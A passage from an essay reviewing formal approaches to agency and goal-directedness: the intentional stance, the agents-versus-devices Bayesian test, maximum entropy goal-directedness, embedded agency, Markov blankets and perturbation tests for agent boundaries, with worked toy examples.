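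Their model has two levels. The lower one contains physical quantities, *x*, such as the states of two neural networks. The upper one contains the functions that these networks compute, *X* and *Y*. A sequence of symbols, *c*, specifies an equation between the functions, such as *XY* = *YX*, meaning that the order in which we apply them makes no difference. Feedback adjusts the physical quantities until the equation holds. Leaving out some other variables, the rules are

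*x*ₜ₊₁ = *p*(*x*ₜ, error(*x*ₜ, *c*ₜ)) and *c*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*c*ₜ)

When *c* changes, the equation changes and the system starts pursuing a new goal. Ohmura and colleagues identify the rule *P* with the "I" that initiates an act. They argue that without this rule the upper level would contribute nothing of its own, because the physical quantities already determine the functions.

However, the same reasoning seems to apply to *c*. A physical system has to store the sequence somewhere, so a complete physical description includes it. The two rules combine into one rule for *x* and *c* together, and the present state still fixes every later state. The model shows how goals can change according to their own rule, but not how an agent determines anything that its complete physical state does not. A heating system that switches between day and night temperatures has a similar structure, although Ohmura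 and colleagues want goals to be relations rather than fixed values. Self-maintenance was supposed to explain how a system creates its own boundary and how it arrives at "meaningful" goals. Ohmura and colleagues set aside the first question and admit that the answer to the second is unclear, yet they claim to meet all three of the 2009 conditions.

### Torpedoes and rescuers

A defender of optimisation-based definitions can point out that a homing torpedo steers strongly, corrects for disturbances and destroys itself when it succeeds, so self-maintenance cannot explain its behaviour. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept that the torpedo steers, but they deny that the target is the torpedo's own goal. Many writers on optimisation would also hesitate to call every optimising system an agent. To this extent, the two sides are defining different things, because optimisation-based definitions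 are about where a system pushes the world, while Barandiaran and colleagues are asking for whom the result counts as success.

Self-sacrifice is a harder case because the goal does seem to belong to the agent. Suppose a parent runs into a burning house to save a child and dies because they knew which room the child was in. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, this information has negative value if we follow only the parent during the fire, just like the information of an organism that avoids food. The parent can still have a large amount of semantic information, which includes information that harms survival as well as information that helps it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which quantity would best identify agents, but neither identifies the rescue as the parent's goal.

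One could reply that the parent is an agent because of a lifetime of eating, sleeping and avoiding danger, and that agents can then acquire other goals. This is plausible, but it implies that a goal can be an agent's own without serving its survival. Barandiaran and colleagues do allow norms that come from self-sustaining psychological or cultural patterns rather than from biological needs, and a parent's devotion might be such a pattern. But if any lasting commitment counts as maintaining a pattern, self-maintenance is no longer much help in identifying which goals are a system's own.

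The two sides disagree about a machine that pursues a target flexibly and adapts when its actions have new consequences, but has no need to keep itself going. Kenton and colleagues' test could count it as an agent, while the 2009 definition could not. The parent's case weakens the argument for excluding the machine, because rescuing the child can be the parent's goal even though it does nothing to keep the parent alive. Unlike the machine, though, the parent was already a living thing with needs, so the case does not prove that something without needs can have a goal of its own.

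## Inferring goals from how well they predict behaviour

Someone playing chess against a computer will do better by assuming that the program is trying to win than by studying its circuits. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that this kind of usefulness is what justifies saying that a system has goals. On his view, it doesn't matter whether the system is alive or needs anything, and there is little room to ask further whether the goal is really its own.

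Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume it will do what someone designed it to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act on them.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Newton's laws are the easier way to predict a falling stone, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20°C" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe by its goal, because a mechanical description consists mostly of a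 huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

This approach works in a deterministic world because it compares two descriptions of a system rather than two possible futures. Even a system with only one possible future can be easier to predict from a goal than from its parts, as with the friend driving to the airport.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A "device" description is a rule that says what the system will do given what it has received and done so far. An "agent" description consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. Let *M*_device be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the device descriptions, with a prior weight for each, and let *M*_agent be the same average over agent descriptions. If we consider the two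 classes equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_agent / (*M*_agent + *M*_device)

They tried this on paths through a small maze with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move. This gave 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there were about 10¹⁴ possible deterministic rules. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal. The device and agent descriptions both allowed for occasional deviations.

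| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

A path that followed the walls was also classified as a device, although someone might describe it as avoiding walls. The roundabout route is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one, partly because it is longer and partly because a simple rule already predicts the direct route fairly well.

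How the method classifies a path depends on which descriptions are available. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals now and then. With a fixed goal, the same path would look much more like the work of a device. The method also has to assign the random path to one of the two classes, even though giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter predicts that path better than either class does.

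This dependence is easy to calculate in the eight-position world. Suppose the device can command left, right or no move, and we have watched it at every position. An agent description names one of the eight positions as the goal and assumes the device always gives the best command for reaching it. Only the description with position 3 as the goal fits what we saw. Only one device description also fits, but the number of alternatives to it depends on which device descriptions we allow. If we ignore mistakes and weight all descriptions in a class equally, the results are as follows.

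| Device descriptions allowed | How many | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Any command at each of the eight positions | 6,561 | 99.9% |
| One command each for left of 3, on 3 and right of 3 | 27 | 77% |
| "Move towards position *n*", for any *n* | 8 | 50% |

The device's behaviour is the same in all three rows, and watching it for longer would not change the figures. A tilted track that moved the token the same way would get the same probabilities as a motor with a sensor.

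Allowing every computable rule as a device description does not remove the problem. Orseau and colleagues consider doing this and halving a rule's weight for each extra bit in the program that expresses it. But one possible program is a planner that takes a goal and works out the best action. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, using a program that is longer by the length of the planner. That fixed length limits how far the agent description can ever be ahead, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues also suggest penalising slow programs, since planning takes time. Agent descriptions would not be penalised for planning time, so nearly everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting each goal's length twice, but they give no independent reason for doubling it.

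### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Instead of asking whether a system is an agent, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a supposed goal helps to predict its decisions. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, has four steps:

1. Choose which variables are the system's decisions, and a utility function that represents the goal.
2. For each level of expected utility the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
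3. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

If π is the system's actual policy and π* one of the policies from step 2, the score is

MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ (log π*(*D* | what the system observes) − log(1/*n*)) ]

The sum is over decisions *D*, *n* is the number of options for each, and the average E is over what happens when the system follows π. The second step allows for incompetent agents. It also assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does, because the most random policy at a given level of success has no other pattern.

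Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and then goes one way or the other. If it goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, the policy that best predicts it does the same, and with logarithms to base 2 the score is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit. One that does so 75% of the time scores about 0.19 bits, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The score falls quickly because a mouse that goes the other way a quarter of the time is hard to predict, even for someone who knows what it wants.

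A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, though they note that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance. A mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 with respect to the cheese because it goes towards the cheese only half the time, so knowing where the cheese is does not help us predict its turns.

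Unlike some measures of optimisation, this one does not depend on the zero or unit of the utility function. Its baseline is a random choice from the list of options, so the score depends on that list. The score also grows with the length of the task. If the utility counts the ticks that the token spends on 3, a device that always gives the single best of three commands scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per tick. It continues to score this while holding the token still, whereas under Yudkowsky's measure the token's position scores 3 bits however long it stays there.

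MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards anything it cannot affect. Suppose our hypothesis is that the mouse wants rain. Since nothing it does affects the weather, every policy gives the same expected amount of rain. The second step keeps only the most random of these policies, which is to choose actions at random. The hypothesis therefore predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than guessing, and its score is 0. This argument does not rule out Filan's liver example, because his liver does affect his bank balance.

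As with targets chosen after the fact, we can invent a utility function that rewards exactly the actions a deterministic system takes, which gives the system the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over variables such as the states of the system's surroundings, and not over its own actions. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed it is towards that text.

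This rules out some trivial goals. A device that always leaves the token where it is cannot get the maximum score for any ranking of positions, because each position would have to be better than its neighbours. But this works only if the same action can lead to different outcomes. If the mouse always ends up on the side it chose, a goal about its position is almost a goal about its action, and a mouse that always turns right scores 1 bit for wanting to be on the right.

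The measure also has trouble distinguishing means from ends. If the mouse's decisions give no further information about some final outcome once we know an intermediate state, the intermediate state scores at least as high as the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this is useful in practice, because a system with goals for next week will already look goal-directed about tomorrow. But a high score cannot show that the mouse's position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese, as Kenton and colleagues' test could. Nor can the score distinguish the rock that fits a pipe by accident from one that somebody cut to fit.

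### What the experiments measured

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated world of 40 squares. An agent had to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushed it an extra square towards the edge. They calculated one score for the actual reward and another for the best utility function that a neural network could find. The scores use natural logarithms, so each unit is about 1.4 bits.

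In the first experiment, the agent acted at random a set proportion of the time. With 10% random moves, it scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. With 90%, it scored almost zero for both.

The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain that success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies do well. The score for the best utility function found stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those were its goal.

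These results broadly fit the theory, with some complications. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for the one-square goal, but the score fell to 2.4 when only a tenth of the moves were random, which is a surprisingly steep drop. This is probably because the measure assumes that an imperfect agent makes minor mistakes more often than serious ones, while this agent was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. People's mistakes may not fit that assumption either. For the one-square goal, the best utility function found also scored less than the actual reward, 34.3 against 37.8. This could not happen if the search covered every possible utility function and always found the best one. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their search gives only a lower bound.

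They also acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different places. They treat a high score as evidence of goal-directedness and a low one as inconclusive, since the system may be pursuing something we didn't measure.

### Whether any system fails the test

Some researchers ask which goals and beliefs we could consistently attribute to a system, without asking whether doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a machine whose internal workings we know. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of its surroundings. An interpretation map assigns each internal state of the machine probabilistic beliefs about the parts of its surroundings it cannot see. When an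 input changes the machine's state, these beliefs must change as Bayes' theorem requires, and the machine's output must always be the best action given its current beliefs.

Suppose a machine has a dial with three settings, which we interpret as "the cheese is on the left", "the cheese could be on either side" and "the cheese is on the right". The cheese never moves and smells are never misleading. If a smell from the left turns the dial from the middle to the left, and the machine then goes left, the interpretation fits the machine's behaviour so far. If a second smell from the left turned the dial back to the middle, the interpretation would fail, because getting the same evidence again should not make anyone less certain.

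Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation of this kind. The surroundings in the interpretation need not resemble the real ones, so an agent can be badly mistaken and still be consistent. The definition requires exact Bayesian reasoning, which probably excludes every animal. Biehl and Virgo present it as one example of what a formal account of agency could look like.

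In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only a system's external behaviour, including how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. They combine beliefs and goals into a single imagined environment that sometimes produces a success signal, which the system may not be able to detect. A system is optimal for that environment if no other behaviour would give a higher probability of at least one success.

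They prove that every deterministic system is the unique optimum for some environment of this kind. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from what the system does permanently rules out success. A stone therefore counts as a perfect agent that believes it must do exactly what stones do to succeed. A system that behaves randomly cannot be uniquely optimal, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would do just as well. However, random behaviour can be uniquely optimal if the available policies are restricted, as they are for an agent with no memory.

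Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether its first action succeeded. There is a 90% chance that it did, and then a second success requires pressing A. There is a 10% chance that it failed, and then a first success requires pressing B. An agent that wants at least one success should press B, because A could only bring a second. An observer could say that the agent believes it has failed, or that it thinks it has probably succeeded but does not care about succeeding twice. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

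*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper by the same writers, says these results call into question whether Orseau and colleagues' approach can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents. If every deterministic behaviour is optimal for something, optimality is not unique to agents.

This is a good argument against defining agents as systems that are optimal for some goal, but Orseau and colleagues do not rely on optimality alone. When the only possible goals are four balloons, running in circles is not a good way to reach any of them. Penalising longer goals, as Yudkowsky does, also removes the advantage of a goal that only restates the behaviour. The theorem shows that behaviour can distinguish agents from devices only if we first restrict or weight the possible goals. McGregor and colleagues do not claim that all attributions are equally good, but they admit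 that their framework cannot yet determine which are better. They suspect that this depends on the limits on a system's memory and computing power.

### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise the point. They start from the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues set out, and argue that we can apply them only after making four commitments, which together form a reference frame:

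1. A boundary between the system and its surroundings.
2. A reference object, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions.
3. A principle for distinguishing meaningful goals from meaningless ones.
4. A choice of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

The boundary we draw around a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball might count as the source of its own fall if we left the ball out of the model. We could attribute to a rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if adapting means any change in output, but not if it means changing the rule.

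Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that we have to choose. We learn nothing new about rocks by supposing that the rock has the goal of convincing people, and that is a reason to reject a frame that counts this goal as meaningful. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames, but leave the question open.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments target MacDermott and colleagues. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so they say we cannot distinguish it from pursuing cheese. They make the same point about a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it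 turns.

In all three cases every policy achieves the same result, so the measure gives 0. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this for the maze without cheese, but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. That is true, but it isn't a problem if the score measures evidence of goals, because none of these cases provides any. The maze without cheese does show a real limitation. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of it is surely looking for cheese, and we could confirm this by putting some in. The measure describes only what the mouse's behaviour shows in one setting, so it can miss goals that the mouse has no way to reveal there.

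Their argument about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it or not to be hungry, and it may want the food now or for later. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same path, so they get the same score. We can separate some of them by offering the mouse other foods, but we can always add another detail to the goal, and no finite set of experiments will test every addition.

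They also imagine two mice competing for the cheese. If one mouse sees its rival walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what the rival expects it to think. They argue that this makes the calculation intractable, which may well be true, but a value can be definite even if it is hard to calculate.

Methods that look inside a system can also depend on a choice of frame. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had to decide in advance what kind of training counts as goal-directed. They chose training that scores only a few parts of a text, which they regard as closer to pursuing a distant goal than training that scores every part. They then trained a program to tell from a language model's internal activity which kind of training it had received, and the program worked fairly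 well on models trained on different material. Rajcic and Søgaard object that systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways internally. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given only the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. This does not refute Xu and Rivera's result, because they examined activity rather than weights.

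### The comparison with velocity

A natural reply is that a quantity can be relative to a frame of reference and still be physical, as a train's velocity is. Likewise, once we fix the mouse's options, the variables and the possible goals, its score is a fact about the mouse, and anyone who calculates it correctly will get the same result.

This is enough to answer the charge that goal-directedness is merely subjective, but velocity has more structure than goal-directedness does. Physicists can define a frame exactly, and they have a rule for converting velocities between frames. In everyday physics, some quantities, such as the distance between two trains at a given moment, are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues have not yet formally defined a frame, and we generally cannot infer a mouse's score for other goals from its score of 1 bit for cheese.

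Some beginnings of such a structure exist. Rescaling a utility function doesn't change the score, and a system scores 0 for anything it cannot affect, whichever utility function we choose. The theorem about intermediate states also gives a limited rule for comparing frames, since it establishes which of two scores must be at least as high as the other.

The comparison with velocity also fails in a way that may help the defender of agency. Velocity is relative because no state of uniform motion is physically privileged, but frames for agency are not all equally good, since some goals predict far more than others for the same length of description. "It wants to win at Go" predicts more of the network's behaviour than the equally short "it likes to play in the corners". It will also keep predicting if we change the opponent or the position, whereas a goal fitted to one game will probably fail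 in the next. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues suggest testing goals under changed conditions.

Yudkowsky accepts that how much a goal helps with prediction still depends on who is predicting. Knowing that the network's goal is to win helps people and computers with realistic limits a lot, and this advantage is a fact about the network and those limits. So a frame can be privileged for a broad class of observers but not for all of them.

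Even then, the best frame will not always give a clear answer. In the eight-position world, a goal and a mechanical rule predict the device's behaviour equally well. If prediction is the only justification for attributing goals, the device's behaviour does not favour either description.

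## Drawing the boundary between agent and surroundings

Suppose a dog and a sheep always end up side by side, wherever they start in a field and however often we separate them. They could converge because the dog chases the sheep or because the sheep follows the dog. Watching which one moves doesn't settle the question, because a sheep may do most of the walking even when a sheepdog is steering it into a pen.

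Flint's conditions for an optimizing system have the same limitation, which is why they could not settle whether Filan or his liver was trying to earn money. Most other tests of agency, including Kenton and colleagues' procedure, start with variables that a modeller has already separated.

### Agents inside their world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe Alexei, who plays a video game that he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller, so it is clear where he stops and the game begins. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her, and the laws of physics do not specify which events are her inputs and which are her outputs.

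Standard theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei. AIXI, a model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, outputs an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be producing what it receives, gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but a computer could run any of the worlds AIXI considers, so none of those worlds could contain AIXI.

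Emmy's position makes it hard to say what choosing is. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and knows for certain that it will take the $10. The probability that it takes the $5 is then zero, so working out what would follow from taking the $5 requires dividing zero by zero.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do even worse. Suppose it looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

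1. If this sentence has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of the sentence is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So a proof of the sentence would make it true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
4. According to Löb's theorem, whenever a logic can prove that a proof of some sentence would make it true, it can prove the sentence itself.
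5. A proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

Drescher's account of choice relied on a relation between an action and what would be the case if it were taken. The example shows that this relation can't be ordinary logical implication, at least for an agent that can reason about its own program. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tries to state AIXI's failures precisely and prove that they occur. It focuses on a variant of AIXI that predicts its actions as well as its observations, as Emmy would have to.

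The boundary is also hard to draw when an agent has copies. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, they will do the same thing. Demski and Garrabrant point out that either robot might regard itself as controlling one body or both, depending on where we draw the boundary around "yourself".

### Boundaries made of information

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates some variables from the rest statistically. Let *z* stand for the variables inside, *s* for those outside and *b* for the blanket. Then

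*p*(*s*, *z* | *b*) = *p*(*s* | *b*) *p*(*z* | *b*)

Once we know the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside, and vice versa.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate this with a burglar alarm that responds to movement, which a neighbour's cat may cause. Suppose there is movement on 80% of nights when the cat visits and on 20% of other nights, and that the alarm sounds on 90% of nights with movement and 10% of nights without. The alarm then sounds on 74% of nights when the cat visits and 26% of other nights, so knowing whether the cat visited helps us predict the alarm. But if we know there was movement, the chance of the alarm sounding is 90% whether or not the cat came, because movement is a blanket between the cat and the alarm.

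Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets to simplify such calculations. They have since become central to the free energy principle, the theory developed by Friston and others that living things persist by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Many of its supporters use blankets to say where a thing ends. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*, for example, treats sensory receptors and muscles as the blanket between a brain and the outside world, and the cell membrane and actin filaments as the blanket of a bacillus.

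Bruineberg and colleagues object that this confuses a feature of a statistical model with a physical boundary. In their full example, the burglar alarm also responds to power surges, and two neighbours, Gloria and John, telephone when they hear it. John has tinnitus and sometimes calls when the alarm is silent. By the standard rule, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The alarm's blanket therefore includes John's tinnitus, which is not part of the alarm's physical boundary.

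Bruineberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, call the Markov blanket a "Pearl blanket" when it is used as a statistical tool and a "Friston blanket" when it is taken to be a physical boundary. They argue that the mathematics alone does not justify inferring the second from the first. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that there is a continuum between the two readings. This may be right, since some models follow a system's physical structure much more closely than others, but judging how closely a model does so still requires evidence from outside the model.

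In the eight-position world, if we know exactly where the token starts, every variable has only one possible value, so the blanket equation holds however we divide the variables. A blanket is informative only if there is a range of possible starting states, which a finite score in bits also requires.

With a random start, the sensor reading (left of 3, on 3 or right of 3) is a blanket between the token's position and the motor's command. But if a tilted track moves the token instead, the slope under the token is also a blanket between its position and the force on it. The equation is also symmetrical between the token and the motor, so we can't use it to identify either as the agent.

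### Finding blankets that move

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) accepts that a blanket marks only one possible way to divide a system. Every small element has a blanket at every moment, and the number of blankets grows very rapidly with the number of elements. Earlier work often limited the choice by requiring a blanket to keep the same elements over time. Beck and Ramstead argue that this rule excludes a flame travelling along a fuse, because the flame keeps moving to new material, but still counts any arbitrary stretch of the fuse as an object.

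Their method instead labels each element at each moment as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment. The labels can change, but an element cannot go from inside the object to the environment without first being part of the boundary. A few variables describe how the elements with each label behave as a group. The algorithm then searches for the labels and variables that give the simplest good account of how the whole system behaves. For the fuse, the boundary is the moving point between burned and unburned material.

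The method correctly labelled the parts of a simulated cell, a burning fuse, a Newton's cradle and the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system. Of these, only the cell is even somewhat like an agent. Beck and Ramstead set out to find objects, and they partly succeeded with objects whose material changes. But a description can be simple whether or not the object it describes steers anything.

### Patterns in space and time

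Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, also wants to find things that move in worlds where a single law applies everywhere, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A glider is a small shape that travels across this grid, so it can't be defined as a fixed list of cells. Such a list also can't describe how the glider might have been somewhere else if the grid had started differently. Biehl therefore defines an entity as a pattern of particular values in particular cells at particular times, which can cover the entity's whole life.

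He proposes that the parts of an entity should make each other more probable, just as half a living organism rarely occurs without the other half. For each way of dividing a pattern into parts, one calculates

log₂ [ *p*(whole pattern) / product of the *p*(part) ]

The pattern counts as an entity if the lowest of these values is above zero. Finding the lowest value takes a lot of computation, because even ten variables can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways. Biehl calculated the entities only for two tiny systems, each with two binary variables and three time steps.

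In the eight-position world with the device on and a random start, the path 5, 4, 3, 3 over ticks 0 to 3 has probability 1/8, since only a token that starts on 5 follows it. The weakest division separates off the last position, which has probability 7/8, and gives log₂(8/7), or about 0.2 bits. This is above zero, so the path is an entity. If we add tick 4, when the token is on 3 wherever it started, the last position has probability 1 and separating it off gives zero, so the longer path is not an entity.

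So integration and steering do not always occur together. The more reliably a device reaches its target, the less the rest of its history raises the probability of success, and an outcome that is certain cannot belong to any entity. Conversely, Biehl notes that a soap bubble is an entity but not an agent, and he leaves goals for later work.

His definitions of perception and action work for any choice of entities, so we can apply them to the device. He defines perception by taking all the possible entities with the same past and grouping their surroundings by what the entities do next. The token may start in any of eight positions, but these have only three different effects on the device's first command, so the device has three possible perceptions.

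Under Biehl's definition, an entity acts if a different entity could be in exactly the same surroundings at that moment and do something else next. The definition compares histories with different starting states, so it allows for action in a deterministic world. If the device's stored target is 3 in every history, the device never acts, because the token's position determines the device's command. If the target is 3 in some histories and 5 in others, then when the token is on 4, one version of the device commands a move left and another commands a move right, so both versions act.

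But suppose the owner always remembers which number the device contains. The owner's memory is part of the surroundings, so the two versions can no longer share surroundings, and neither acts. The definition therefore makes action depend on whether anything outside the entity already settles what it will do. Baker has a similar worry, that an optimisation algorithm would stop being one for a programmer who understood it.

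Biehl and Virgo (2026), in *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems*, start with only a set of states and an update rule, with no cells or parts. To describe such a system as containing things, an observer has to choose the places where things can be, how to tell what is in each place, and which changes those things can undergo. A glider, for example, has sixteen shapes if its direction and handedness count as part of its shape, but only two if they count as part of its place.

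They also suggest a test of these choices. There should always be exactly one way to explain each update with the fewest changes. If a glider disappears from one place and reappears next to it, one movement explains this with fewer changes than a disappearance and an appearance. But if the observer allows gliders to jump any distance, two gliders might each have gone to either of the new places, so the explanation is not unique and the choice fails the test. An observer can therefore choose badly, even though the system does not dictate the choice.

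### An automaton with a given boundary

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, take the opposite approach by assuming that an agent exists inside a world and working out when it has a proper boundary. Their world is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation, and local, meaning each cell's next value depends on only a few cells around it. The Game of Life is an example.

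The agent is an automaton with input cells *X*, output cells *Y* and internal cells Θ. One rule determines its next internal state from its input and current internal state, and another determines its output. Let *b*ᵏ(Θ) be all the outside cells that can affect the internal cells within *k* ticks. The central result requires

*b*ᵏ(Θ) = *X*

for some *k*. In other words, everything that can reach the inside in that time has to count as input. If so, we can treat the automaton as an agent that receives observations and chooses actions, and the rest of the world as a decision problem whose full state it cannot see. Unlike a Markov blanket, this boundary needs no probabilities, and Lewandowski and colleagues assume a deterministic world.

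The condition can require a large amount of input. In the Game of Life, eight neighbours affect a cell after one tick, and 24 surrounding cells affect it after two. For a block of 100 by 100 cells, the input over ten ticks would consist of 4,400 surrounding cells. For a person, it would include every molecule that touches the skin and any object that hits the body, as well as what the eyes and ears receive.

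We can always satisfy the condition by defining the input as whatever surrounds the inside, but then an empty patch of the grid satisfies it too. The result therefore does not help us find agents, but it does show that an agent can have a formal boundary even if it is made of the same material as its world. It also matters for Emmy, because an automaton with a limited number of internal states cannot produce every possible sequence of behaviour, however well it is designed, while the world around it has no such limit.

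### Disturbing one part at a time

The way a system steers may be a better guide to the boundary. We can change each part of the system while it is running and see whether the system recovers, fails or changes its target. If it corrects the change, the part belongs to what it steers. If it fails, the part is at least necessary for the steering. If it steers towards a new target, the part probably contains the goal.

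Here are the results for the eight-position world when the device has a sensor, a motor and a stored number.

| Part | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Someone moves it from 4 to 7 | Recovers |
| Stored number | 3 becomes 5 | New target |
| Motor | Someone cuts its wire | Fails |
| Track | A wall goes up between 4 and 5 | Fails for tokens on the right |
| Power supply | Someone unplugs it | Fails |
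| Sensor | Left and right change places | Token goes to an end of the track |

The test separates the token from the stored number, as we would hope, but it does not separate the motor from the power supply or the track. If everything that causes failure counted as part of the agent, a person would include the oxygen in the room. It seems better to use failure only to identify what the steering depends on, and to look for the agent around the part that sets the target.

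If the sensor reverses left and right, the device drives the token to one end or the other, unless the token starts on 3. We can call this either a failure or a new target, as with Bedau's faulty thermostat.

The test works just as well if a tilted track replaces the motor. It then identifies the track as the part that sets the target, and therefore does the steering, but hardly anyone would call the track an agent. The test finds a boundary within a steering system but does not show whether the system contains an agent.

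The test can also give the wrong answer when parts back each other up. Suppose the device has two motors, and either can do the work alone. If we break one, the token still reaches 3, so neither motor seems necessary. To discover their role, we have to break both at once. In general, we may have to test every combination of parts, and ten parts have 1,023 combinations.

A tree is hard to divide into a part that steers and a part that is steered. If it loses a branch, it grows more wood and leaves, so the branch seems to be part of what the tree steers. But the leaves on that branch were also making sugar that the tree uses to repair itself elsewhere. Roots and branches also support each other. Almost any part can be repaired or help repair the others, depending on which part we damage.

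The tree also has no separate part like the stored number, because its DNA is in every cell. The test still roughly distinguishes the tree from the soil and the air. It gives no clean division within the tree, which is probably the correct result.

The test still works when the material changes. If we replace the sensor with an identical one, the device works as before, so the part's role matters rather than the specific matter it is made of. For the same reason, a person can remain the same agent while food, water and air pass through the body.

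### Effects aimed far away

Another approach in agent foundations is to look for parts of the world whose effects are aimed at something distant, measured by the number of intermediate steps of cause and effect. A driver's movements now affect whether the car is at the airport in an hour, through a long series of states of the car and the road. A rock steers nothing beyond itself, even if we could describe it as having the goal of doing whatever it does.

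Most of what crosses a person's skin makes no noticeable difference an hour later. The airport trip depends on which roads the driver takes, and very little on how air molecules bounce off the driver's hair. We can therefore define the driver's actions as the small part of their influence that still matters far away. These actions are the same whether we draw the boundary around the driver or around the driver and the car together, so the boundary's exact position matters less. This fits how drivers often think of the car as part of themselves.

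It also gives a reason not to count a system as steering merely because it acts as it does. We can turn any goal about a distant outcome into a ranking of an agent's actions by how well each one leads to that outcome. But some rankings of actions don't correspond to any ranking of distant outcomes.

Distance is not enough, however. A driver's cough may spread a virus to people in another country, although the driver was not aiming at this. We still need to apply Kenton and colleagues' test of whether the driver would behave differently if the effects changed.

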